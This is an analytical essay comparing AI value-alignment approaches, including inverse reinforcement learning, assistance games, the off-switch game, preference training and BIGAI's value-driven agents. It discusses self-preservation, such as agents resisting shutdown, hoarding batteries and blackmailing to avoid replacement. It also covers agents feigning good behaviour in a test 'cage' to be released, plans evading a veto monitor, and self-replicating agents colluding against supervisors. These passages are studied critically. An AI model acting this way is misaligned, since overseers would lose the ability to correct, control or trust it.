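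Many later methods allow for mistakes, but only random ones. Like the scouts in the 2022 study, they assume that people pick the better option more reliably when it is much better. This assumption works well despite small errors. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the demonstrator is slightly wrong about the goal, the learned reward works in new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own version would. If the demonstrator is merely more erratic than the method assumes, the learned reward changes in scale, but the order of preferences stays the same.

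Regular mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose a grandmother forgets her pills on nine evenings out of ten. In the random-error model, the probability that she takes them is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better taking them is for her than not taking them. A probability of 0.1 gives a d of about −2.2, so the robot concludes that she dislikes taking her pills and may stop reminding her. It cannot detect this error from the calculation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a wrong model of how someone decides still produces a definite reward, which may not be the person's real one.

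### Separating values from errors

A better method might try to work out what the grandmother wants and how she goes wrong, both at once. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer can learn at most the resulting policy,

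p(R) = π

For any reward R, some planner produces the observed policy π, because a planner can output π regardless of R.

For example, a father speaks quietly to his children when he is rested and shouts at them when he is tired. At least four explanations fit:

| What he values | How he chooses | What a robot with the same values would try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Well when rested, badly when tired | Stay calm |
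| Quiet when rested, shouting when tired | Perfectly | Shout when its battery is low |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |
| Conflict | Against his own wishes when rested, in line with them when tired | Shout whenever it can |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the robot can't choose between them by watching for longer.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that preferring the simplest favours the wrong explanations. A program that already contains the father's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce the second or third explanation. The first needs a detailed account of how tiredness affects this man. The last is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the signs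 of the values and the planner.

The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is complex. Their reasons are persuasive, though. A proper description of a bias has to include how strong it is, who has it and what it concerns. For instance, they ask why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

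The ambiguity could lead to large losses. If a robot assumes nothing about how rational people are, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

None of this makes people's values unknowable. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. If the father apologises in the evening, most people would take this as a sign that he values calm. But an apology is also behaviour, and the robot can learn from it only if it already assumes that apologies tend to be sincere. The right assumptions may also differ between places. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically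 different ways.

### Learning V from a family

BIGAI's agents face this difficulty when they extend their values by watching "experienced agents". A parent's behaviour, for example, comes from C, U and V together. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, V is the reward, while C and U make up the planner. To copy a parent's values without the parent's failings, an agent would have to separate V from C and U, and He and colleagues give no method for doing so.

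BIGAI does make one strong assumption, its shared list of value dimensions. The list has no entry for "shouting when tired" and doesn't allow for people who value nothing, which rules out the second and third explanations of the father's behaviour. If designers also required every weight to be positive, they would rule out the fourth. Ruling out explanations is a better defence of shared dimensions than the claim that they save time.

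The list still doesn't give the weights. Suppose the father cooks while the baby cries, with the same gains as in the earlier example, 0.6 in satiety for cooking and 0.7 in care for calming the baby. If he is sure he can calm the baby, his choice means that satiety has more than 0.54 of the total weight. If he thinks he has only an even chance, cooking is the better choice for any satiety weight above 0.37. His choice could therefore mean that he puts his dinner first, or that he puts the baby first but doubts he can help. The robot needs to know how skilled he is, and how skilled he thinks he is, before it can learn his priorities.

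The demonstrator may also be improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to allow for human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. For example, a new father who puts nappies on backwards does so because he is still learning, not because he prefers them that way. This matters particularly for BIGAI's theory, which holds that every agent's skills and values develop, including the demonstrator's.

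### Assistance games

Even if a robot infers perfectly what people want, that doesn't settle what it should do with the information. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. They write, "We don't want the robot to want coffee", because it should instead want the people to have some.

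In BIGAI's theory, by contrast, demonstrations add to the agent's own V. A family would hope for this with some values, such as a father's honesty. But a robot that copied his wish for coffee would gain nothing useful, and copying his wish for obedience could make it dangerous. Designers would have to decide value by value which ones the robot should adopt, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the robot the single fixed objective of maximising the person's reward.

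"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game between a person and a robot, who both receive the reward that the person's values assign. Those values depend on one or more numbers, θ, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to teach it to the robot. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

Teaching can look different from ordinary efficient behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and the person ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot learns from this only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If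 she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that knows she is trying to teach it can infer that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

These games are hard to solve. In the original method, one plan had to specify what the person would do for every possible θ. With four possible actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 4¹⁰ such plans, or about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Its method also drops the requirement that the person be fully rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still chose actions that taught the robot about θ, and the robot interpreted them correctly.

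Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with the way economists think about employers and employees. An employee has his own desires, so the employer has to find incentives for him to work for her benefit. They argue that an AI system has no such desires, and that it goes wrong only because people can't tell it exactly what they want. BIGAI's agent is more like the employee because it has its own V.

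### The off-switch calculation

An assistance robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people stop it, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed with a simple model. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is. The robot has three options:

| Option | Expected value to the person |
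|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Propose the action and let her decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Letting her decide is best because she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains 4 compared with acting at once. In general, the gain over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good outcomes (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm of the bad ones (0.4 × 10 = 4). The gain is positive whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible.

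If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits for the human to agree, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it expects her to stop a good action one time in ten, waiting yields only 9, and the robot has a reason to disable the off switch.

Human error matters for an uncertain robot as well. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. The paper uses a more lenient model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless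 car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

The robot therefore becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident, even though it may be wrong. If the true reward isn't among those it considers possible, more evidence can make it more confident in a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here, because the robot defers on the assumption that the person acts roughly in line with her wishes, which it can't establish just by watching her. If it instead believed that she always chose the opposite of what she wanted, it would interpret "stop" as a sign that she wanted it to continue.

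### What an agent with its own V gains by deferring

Now suppose the robot has a value of its own, tidiness, which the action raises by 10 whatever it does to the person. If the robot cares only about tidiness, acting at once yields 10. Letting her decide yields 6 on average, because she will permit the action 60% of the time. The robot loses 4 by deferring, and her decision gives it no information it can use.

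A robot might also care about the person. With k as the weight on her values, as in the vacuuming example, the scores are:

acting at once: 10(1 − k) + 2k = 10 − 8k

letting her decide: 0.6 × [10(1 − k) + 10k] = 6

It defers only if k is more than 0.5. An assistance robot has k = 1, which gives the original figures of 2 and 6.

The agent that He and colleagues describe is less certain, because it doesn't know in advance how each scene will affect its values. This gives it some reason to consult people. Suppose it values human safety and wants to put a heavy pot on a shelf, but doesn't know whether the shelf will hold. If the grandfather built the shelf, asking him serves the agent's own value, because he might know about a loose bracket.

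However, the agent would be asking him about the shelf, not about how much safety should matter. If he tells it to stop fussing because he would rather have his independence, he tells it nothing about the shelf or the pot. An assistance robot would treat his complaint as evidence about its objective, but an agent with its own V has reason to do so only if it believes his objections are a good guide to its own values. BIGAI's shared dimensions make this belief reasonable where the agent's values concern people's welfare, but not for a drive that serves only the agent, such as its own comfort.

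BIGAI's design does better when a person's goal would harm someone else. An assistance robot pursues the person's reward whatever it is, so if a woman wants to read her neighbour's letters, the robot should help her steal them. A BIGAI agent that values honesty could refuse. Researchers could include the neighbour's reward in the assistance game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as a subject for later work. But somebody would then have to decide how much the neighbour's reward counts, which is the same sort of moral choice that BIGAI's designers face when they set the weights in V.

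### Preference training and written constitutions

Language models get their values differently. A developer trains a network to predict an enormous amount of text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next and applies preference learning to pairs of answers. People or other models compare the answers in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The usual formula is the one from the pill example, with d as the difference between the two scores. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate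 reward model.

When developers use a written constitution, the model's own judgements replace many of these human comparisons. In the original version, the model also rewrites its answers to fit the principles. Developers' documents have since become much longer and now deal with conflicts between principles. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that puts the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then users' wishes. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to put not undermining human oversight ahead of even its other ethical commitments during the present stage of AI development. The document mostly gives reasons and contains only a few absolute prohibitions.

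Such a document can state what BIGAI's formulas leave out, including that the system should accept correction. It can also express distinctions that a list of weights can't. No single weight on safety both let the grandfather walk to the shop and kept the scissors from the toddler, but a sentence about respecting adults' decisions and protecting children covers both cases. But nobody can tell from the sentence how the model will apply it, because that depends on the network's parameters, and a model can repeat a principle correctly and still break it.

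### Do language models absorb conflicting values?

He and colleagues object that language models learn from text that contains conflicting values. This is true, but developers use preference training and constitutions to select among those values.

A simplified calculation shows how this selection works, and where it stops. Under the standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

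new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a family asks who should sweep the floor, and the untrained model says "the daughter" half the time and "take turns" the other half. If "take turns" scores 2 points more and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the trained model gives this answer about 98% of the time. If the starting model gave it only 1% of the time, the same training raises it to just 36%. Training can strongly favour one side of a disagreement, but it starts from whatever the text made likely. It also covers only the kinds of question that developers thought to include.

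Recent evidence suggests that the selection produces fairly coherent results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares about 150,000 answers from language models with 95,000 human responses, using the World Values Survey and Schwartz's ten types of value. It reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models. The models' answers vary with context, and no single set of scores for Schwartz's ten values describes them accurately, but the paper attributes this variation to identifiable influences rather than random noise.

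This is evidence against the view that a model adopts a different morality with each sentence. It is weaker evidence about how models behave, because they were answering survey questions, not acting in a home. The paper also defines a model's values as the stable part of its preferences, so their stability is partly true by definition.

A coherent set of values may still be the wrong set. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares language models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral foundations, and finds that American values persist in models made in China. The paper's explanations are speculative because companies keep their training data secret. It suggests that Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones, or that standard training methods and the available data may favour the values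 of "a narrow slice of humanity".

The finding therefore gives some support to He and colleagues' worry about "mainstream societal norms", though the problem here is uniformity rather than conflict. It also raises a problem for BIGAI's own experiments, because any American bias in GPT-4.1 could affect ValuePlanner, whatever weights its designers choose.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether anyone can separate a language model's values from its knowledge. It argues that a model told to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would look for suitable machinery and materials, but would never suggest using human flesh, because it selects steps that are plausible and relevant, and its sense of what is plausible already contains human values. If this is right, BIGAI's division into U and V doesn't fit language models.

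The paper goes too far in putting the probability of such a suggestion at zero. In Anthropic's experiment with a fictional company, models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, which most people wouldn't regard as a commonsense step. Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing tasks, which favours steps that work, whether or not a person would have thought of them. The closer a system comes to planning for results, the more it matters whether its goals are good, and the more BIGAI's distinction applies to it.

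### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Whose values the system pursues | Where they are represented | Is the system uncertain about them? | How they change | How people correct them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The demonstrator's | An inferred reward function | In some versions, which keep a probability for each possible reward | With new demonstrations | Demonstrate again, or change the assumptions about human error |
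| Assistance games | The person's | The robot's beliefs about θ | Yes, by design | The beliefs change with each human action, while θ stays fixed | Object, teach or use the off switch |
| Preference training | Those of the people who compare answers, and of the developers who instruct them | A reward model, then the language model's parameters | Usually not, since the reward model gives one score | With further training | Collect new comparisons and retrain |
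| Written constitution | Those its writers choose | A text and the language model's parameters | Not in numbers, though the text can call for caution | When developers revise the text or the training | Edit the text and retrain |
| BIGAI's theory | The agent's own, which should match people's | Value functions in V and weights in the agent profile | Uncertain how scenes affect them, but not whether they are the right ones | With experience, including new dimensions | Give feedback, rewrite value functions or block actions from outside |

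In practice, these approaches overlap. Zeng and colleagues distinguish top-down methods, which start from stated principles, from bottom-up methods, which learn values from human behaviour. Most developers of language models use both. Peng and colleagues would too, since they accept both value functions written in advance and preference learning. They cite the scout study as an example of learning from human feedback. An engineer could use the same comparisons and formula to train a chatbot's reward model or part of an agent's V.

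The difference lies in how the engineer uses a learned preference. If a family's comparisons show that they like a quiet house, an assistance robot holds this as a belief about the family and drops it when they start throwing parties. If the preference is placed in V, the agent itself wants a quiet house, and it may go on wanting one after the family has changed its mind, unless its designers connect the value to what the family wants now.

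Human error is also a problem for both uses. Suppose someone compares two answers about a rash and picks the one that calls it harmless, although the other correctly advises seeing a doctor. She may want reassurance more than accuracy, or she may want accuracy but have misjudged the answers. Her choice is the same in both cases, so a system trained on it may learn to reassure people who need a doctor.

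## Safety proposals and objections to agents with their own drives

An assistance robot that misreads a family holds a wrong belief, which the family can correct. The same mistake in V would make BIGAI's agent want the wrong thing, so the design relies more heavily on other safeguards. BIGAI's researchers have suggested five: widening the agent's abilities and values in steps; placing separate systems over it that can block its actions; giving it a theory of mind that supports the golden rule; giving people grounds to trust both its skills and its values; and making its architecture explicit enough to inspect.

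They describe most of these in a sentence or two. He and his colleagues make safety and ethical alignment central requirements of good AGI research, but the "most important principle" on their list is to advance the theory of intelligence.

### The exchange with Stuart Russell

Zhu explained the stepwise approach in a discussion with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who did much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. They spoke at SafeAI, a workshop at an AI conference in Washington. SafeAI's *Program* (2023) lists a panel on AGI and alignment on 13 February 2023. The moderator, Mark Nitzberg, was the executive director of Russell's research centre, according to SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices*.

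The only account of what Russell and Zhu said seems to be the *Science* feature that BIGAI reprinted. In it, Russell asks how humans could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu answers that researchers can "gradually loosen the capability and value space of agents", giving them more freedom once they have proved safe and controllable. He compares this with robots, which start in a "cage" and slowly gain permissions, and with self-driving cars, which already operate on particular roads. He adds that people will control agents better if they can explicitly represent the agents' cognitive architecture.

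The article is a one-sided source because BIGAI and Zhu's university institute supported it, which only the Chinese text acknowledges. It quotes Zhu directly but paraphrases Russell's question and gives no response from him. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) thank both speakers in the workshop's proceedings, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, but do not report what they said. No recording appears to be public. The date is also slightly puzzling. According to the programme, every session would take place in person, but Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, lists two meetings in France on the same day. He may have joined by video, or one of the records may be wrong.

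The article is therefore decent evidence of Zhu's view but poor evidence of Russell's. Russell's wider position is well documented, though. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) records that he described the central problem to American senators that July as how people can permanently keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are. Keeping such machines in a cage would solve this problem only until the cage failed.

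### Letting the agent out of the cage

Starting small is sensible for any new machine. A household robot could spend a month in an empty flat and another with adults before it meets a toddler, so that its early mistakes damage objects rather than injure a child. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a similar discipline for the whole field, in which safety and capability advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

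Zhu wants to loosen the limits on an agent's values as well as its capabilities, and loosening the limits on values is harder to do safely. In BIGAI's theory, an agent begins with the self-interested values of V₀ and adds social ones later. If researchers follow that order, the most restricted agent cares only about itself, and each loosening adds a value that the earlier tests couldn't cover. After a month with an agent that wants only satiety and comfort, they would know very little about how it will behave once it also wants recognition. It looks much safer to start with an agent that has concern for people and very few skills, and then add skills.

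The comparison with self-driving cars also overlooks that an agent that values its own freedom, unlike a car, might behave well during testing in order to be released. Suppose it could gain 1 unit a day from something its keepers forbid, but they would catch it on the first day and lock it up for good. If it behaves for 100 days, they will release it, and it can then do the forbidden thing for another 900 days. Waiting gains it 900 units instead of 1, so for those 100 days it looks exactly like an agent with no interest in the forbidden thing.

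The cage is still useful because it will catch agents that are clumsy, confused or unable to plan 100 days ahead, which probably includes every agent BIGAI has built so far. It gives the least information about capable agents with strong drives, and Zhu offers no way to measure whether such an agent is safe enough to leave.

### A second system with a veto

Peng and colleagues say it is essential that systems independent of the value-driven agent regulate its tasks and behaviour. The (C, U, V) formulas that He and colleagues published later have no module for this, so the details are still undecided.

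The veto system first has to detect the danger. If it relies on the agent's parse graph, it will miss whatever the agent missed, such as a baby who isn't in the graph. If it has its own cameras and interprets the scene itself, it needs skills close to the agent's. It also has to judge which tasks are harmful. This requires something like a V, so specifying "keep people safe" raises all the same difficulties for the veto system.

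An agent that searches for plans will, in effect, also search for harmful plans that the veto system misses. Suppose 200 harmful plans would raise the agent's values, and the veto system catches 99% of harmful plans, with independent misses. The chance that it misses at least one of the 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The hungry agent in the kitchen plans again whenever an ingredient is missing. If it also plans again after each refusal, it may well find a plan that the veto system misses, without any intention to deceive. Designers could lower the chance of this to about 3% by making the agent stop and call a person after three refusals.

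The veto system shouldn't have drives of its own, or it will need a third system to watch it. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) describes a candidate, an AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and would serve as a monitor and guardrail for agents. If this works, it would make Peng and colleagues' sentence more concrete.

A veto can stop the robot from handing over the scissors, but it can't make the robot pick up the baby. Designers have to use V to address failures to act, and BIGAI's theory is more useful there.

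### The golden rule

According to the *Science* feature, an AGI's human-like behaviour is a risk because not all humans are benevolent. The proposed remedy is a "mutual theory of mind", in which the agent and the people around it each understand what the other thinks and feels. The feature equates this with the golden rule.

The English and Chinese versions give different rules. The English text uses the positive form, to do to others as you would have them do to you, while the Chinese text quotes Confucius's instruction not to impose on others what you don't want yourself. The Chinese rule is more cautious, since an agent can obey it by doing nothing, even when a crying baby needs help.

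Under both forms of the rule, the agent judges what other people want by what it wants itself, and a robot's wants may be a bad guide. A robot that doesn't feel the cold would be happy for someone to open the windows in January, so under the English rule it may open them for the grandmother. A robot that hates water would refuse to bathe the baby under the Chinese rule. BIGAI could reply that this is a reason to give the agent human needs, because then the rule works better. But the agent could instead use its theory of mind to work out what the grandmother would want, and then it wouldn't need wants of its own for comparison.

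A theory of mind also only predicts what people feel. He and colleagues make it part of C, the cognitive architecture, so something in V still has to make the prediction matter. A simple version would be

score = agent's own gain + w × predicted gain to the other person

Better understanding makes the agent's predictions more accurate but does not change w. At w = 0, the agent can understand people perfectly and use that understanding to influence them for its own ends. Yi Zeng, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists a similar long-term risk in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, warning that an AI able to change itself may come to use human limitations to achieve its goal. Such an AI would need a fairly good theory of mind.

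### Trust and inspection

Peng and colleagues want people to trust an AGI's abilities and, more importantly, its values. A family that doubts a robot's values has more to fear if it trusts the robot's abilities, because a skilled robot with bad values can do more harm than a clumsy one.

But trust is a state of the person, so it protects the family only if it rises and falls with how the robot would really behave. A robot can gain trust just by having a pleasant voice. In the scout game, better alignment did not increase trust. To assess safety, researchers would have to measure something else, such as how often people rely on the robot when it is about to fail them.

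He and colleagues use the idea differently. They ask whether one AGI could create another, and answer that trust is the key to "self-discovery, self-replication, and continuous evolution". An agent would first have to understand its own skills and values, and could then build trust with others, including people, digital agents and robots. They don't discuss whether an agent should be able to replicate at all. V would matter considerably more if agents could copy themselves. If each new agent inherits a safety value intact 99% of the time, and no one repairs the failures, only about 61% of lines of descent will still have it after 50 generations. Agents that trust each other could also cooperate against the people who supervise them.

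Zhu's remaining proposal, the explicit architecture, is useful for diagnosis. Engineers could see that the agent had selected satiety when the baby cried, but they would find it harder to see why. He and colleagues suggest neural networks for several of the modules and store the agent's priorities as numbers that a reader may not be able to interpret. An agent that passes inspection may also have different values days later, because BIGAI's design intends its values to change as it develops.

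### What a survival drive adds

Stephen Omohundro's argument for why an agent might protect its goals also applies to staying switched on and gathering resources. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so when it is off, so with some foresight it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take this kind of danger seriously in systems that companies are building now. They warn that AI agents acting without adequate checks could lead to an irreversible loss of human control.

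BIGAI's agent would have a more direct reason to stay on than the coffee robot. Peng and colleagues put survival needs at the bottom of their five levels, and He and colleagues start V with the individual's own safety, health and satiety. A survival drive would also continue after any particular task was done, whereas the coffee robot's motive for staying on ends when the coffee arrives.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let each hour of running be worth 1 unit to the agent, and let each later hour count 0.1% less than the one before. Running indefinitely is then worth 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000. The grandmother wants to get rid of the robot for good, which would be worth 5 to her. The agent gives her wishes 99% of the weight and its own survival 1%:

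staying on: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

letting her switch it off for good: 0.99 × 5 = 4.95

The agent resists, although it is 99% devoted to her. If she switches it off for eight hours at night because the quiet is worth 5 to her, it loses only about 0.08 and doesn't object. So she could switch it off every evening for a year and wrongly conclude that the off switch will also work the one time it matters.

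The same drive gives the agent a reason to collect things. Suppose it puts a weight of 10 on survival and faces a 2% chance of running out of power for good, and each spare battery halves that risk. The first battery is worth 1% of 10, or 0.1, the second 0.05, the third 0.025 and the fourth 0.0125. If each battery in the hall causes the family 0.02 of annoyance, the agent collects three and stops. With ten times the weight on survival, it would collect six. No number of batteries brings the risk to zero, so the limit comes from the weight the agent gives to other people.

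Designers could avoid some of this by choosing the zero point carefully. In the example, V is positive while the agent is running and zero while it is off. If V instead counts only deficits, as D2A does with hunger and loneliness, and an agent that is off has no deficits, then being off is the best state available. That agent wouldn't fight the grandmother, but it might switch itself off in the middle of a task, such as while the baby was in the bath. He and colleagues don't fix a zero point, so whether their agent tries to stay on depends partly on a choice left to whoever builds it.

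### Does the baby need a robot that wants to live?

The best argument for giving agents their own drives is still the example of a baby who cries while the parents are out. A robot that only follows instructions would do nothing, because nobody told it what to do about crying. It couldn't ask the parents in time, and the baby can't give it instructions. An agent with a drive to care for people would go to the baby without being told.

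Some Western researchers also want machines to have more independence. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that people may one day find it desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents. Russell's work supports the opposite view. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* introduces Russell's reply to one of Gardels's essays with the warning that "putting values" in machines is "risky business".

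But the baby example supports only a drive to care for the baby, not a drive for the robot to seek its own safety or comfort. The example doesn't even rule out an assistance robot, which could go to the cot because it estimates that the parents would want it to.

A robot has to look after itself in order to look after anyone else, but this is Omohundro's argument, and it makes a separate survival drive look unnecessary. A capable agent that cares about the baby will keep its battery charged for the baby's sake. Caring about the baby already gives the agent a motive to survive whenever its survival helps the baby, and people worry about agents that are motivated to survive even when it doesn't.

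BIGAI's researchers could answer that a young agent can't reason this far. Animals eat because they are hungry, without working out that starving would be bad for their offspring. However, a simple rule is enough to make a robot vacuum cleaner return to its dock when its battery runs low. The researchers could also say that an agent without needs would never understand people who have them, but a nurse can know that a baby is hungry without being hungry too.

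If the parents buy a newer robot, an agent that wants only the baby's welfare would not object to a replacement that will do the job as well, but one that wants to survive would. Leaving out the survival drive removes the part of this problem that BIGAI would be adding on purpose, though a caring agent may still object because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the new robot will do the job worse.

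### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, arrived at a similar structure from a different direction. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper of 2022, he described an agent that perceives the world, predicts the results of its actions with a "world model", and picks the actions that it expects to keep a certain cost low. The cost has two parts:

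cost = weighted sum of built-in drives + weighted sum of learned forecasts

The built-in part, the "intrinsic cost", measures the agent's discomfort at each moment, with pain and hunger as high cost and pleasure as low. The learned part, the "critic", predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can avoid burning itself on a hot stove. A configurator module adjusts the weights to suit the situation, much as BIGAI's value selector chooses which dimensions of V are active.

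LeCun's examples of drives include a full energy supply, new experiences, influence over the world, contact with people and joy in nearby humans. This list is close to a short version of V, but LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable, so the drives stay fixed while the critic learns. This is meant to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

LeCun has never thought that intelligence inevitably produces survival instincts. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people want to survive and dominate because of how they evolved, and that machines have no such history. The usual reply is Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Either way, LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't apply to a machine whose designers build the instinct in, and LeCun's own 2022 list of drives begins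 to do that by including a full energy supply.

The systems LeCun and his colleagues have built since then leave out the drives. V-JEPA 2, a world model his group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. It moved objects with a robot arm by choosing actions whose predicted result was closest to a goal picture supplied by people. The published results are evidence that a machine can plan with such a model, but they don't test which drives the machine should have. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop world models at his own company.

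### Byrnes and the missing recipe for kindness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has studied that question for several years. He thinks researchers may one day build a brain-like AGI, and he divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and takes up most of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends rewards that shape the desires that the learning subsystem acquires.

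| | BIGAI | LeCun | Byrnes's account of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | V | Intrinsic cost | Steering subsystem |
| Forecasts of how the drives will fare | Learned from value feedback | Critic | Learned "thought assessors" |
| Knowledge and planning | U and C | World model and actor | Rest of the learning subsystem |
| Do the drives themselves change with learning? | Yes, and new ones appear | No | Mostly not, though what a person wants does |

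Innate circuits can react to a sweet taste or perhaps to a cry, but they can't contain a drive about a friend's divorce, because each brain learns the concept of divorce for itself and stores it in its own way. Yet people do worry about their friends' divorces. Byrnes wants to find out how simple innate drives produce that sort of concern, so that engineers could give a machine something similar.

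In 2023 he applied this to LeCun's paper and concluded that the design has an unsolved technical alignment problem. Making the intrinsic cost unchangeable keeps the drives as they are, but nobody knows which drives to build in. A callous agent could be curious and want influence as easily as a kind one, and LeCun devotes only a few words to drives that would make an agent kind.

Joy in nearby humans illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a father, a mother and a grandmother are in the living room, and their joy levels are 8, 7 and 2, because the grandmother is grieving. The average is about 5.7. If the robot persuades her to go to her room, the average rises to 7.5. A designer could use the total instead, which falls from 17 to 15 when she leaves. But the robot could then raise the total to 18.5 by inviting a bored neighbour with a joy level of 3, even if his visit lowers each family member's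 joy by half a point. Neither measure defines joy or specifies how a camera would detect it, and a robot that judges joy by smiles has easier ways to produce smiles than making people happy.

LeCun regards this as ordinary engineering. He has often compared AI safety to the development of reliable jet engines, which took decades of design and testing but no general theory of safety in advance. In 2025, responding to Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts, he proposed built-in guardrails as the machine equivalent of instincts, with submission to humans and empathy at the top and many simple ones below, such as not running people over. The simple ones seem achievable, but somebody still has to write the function for empathy.

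The two men differ most over whether engineers can find that function by trial and error. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automated summary of Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he thinks the pursuit of survival and resources is likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agents that care about future outcomes, and that this makes naive debugging unsafe. Unlike a faulty jet engine, such an agent may try to stay in service. LeCun's method looks sound while agents are weak, and Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as they learn to plan, so both could be right in different decades.

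Byrnes's work since 2025 is mostly about what the missing function might look like. The revised series makes designing reward functions a research priority, alongside studying human social instincts. In two essays from November 2025, he distinguished a reward for other people's happiness from a reward for their approval. The first reward, sympathy, can fail because a person can escape the discomfort of someone else's pain by not thinking about it or by deciding that the sufferer doesn't count. The approval reward can lead to status-seeking, but it seems to work in people even when nobody is watching, since they take pride in what others *would* admire.

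BIGAI lists a drive for reputation in V₊, but the name covers two different drives. One responds only to what people know, so it stops working when no one is watching, as when a child's parents are out. The other responds to what people would think if they knew, so it works even then.

### How far the criticism reaches V

Byrnes's question applies to V with little change. Although He and colleagues name many more social values than LeCun does, including responsibility, etiquette and belonging, they don't write down the function for any of them. The agent would learn from experience how scenes affect its values, but they don't specify what would score that experience.

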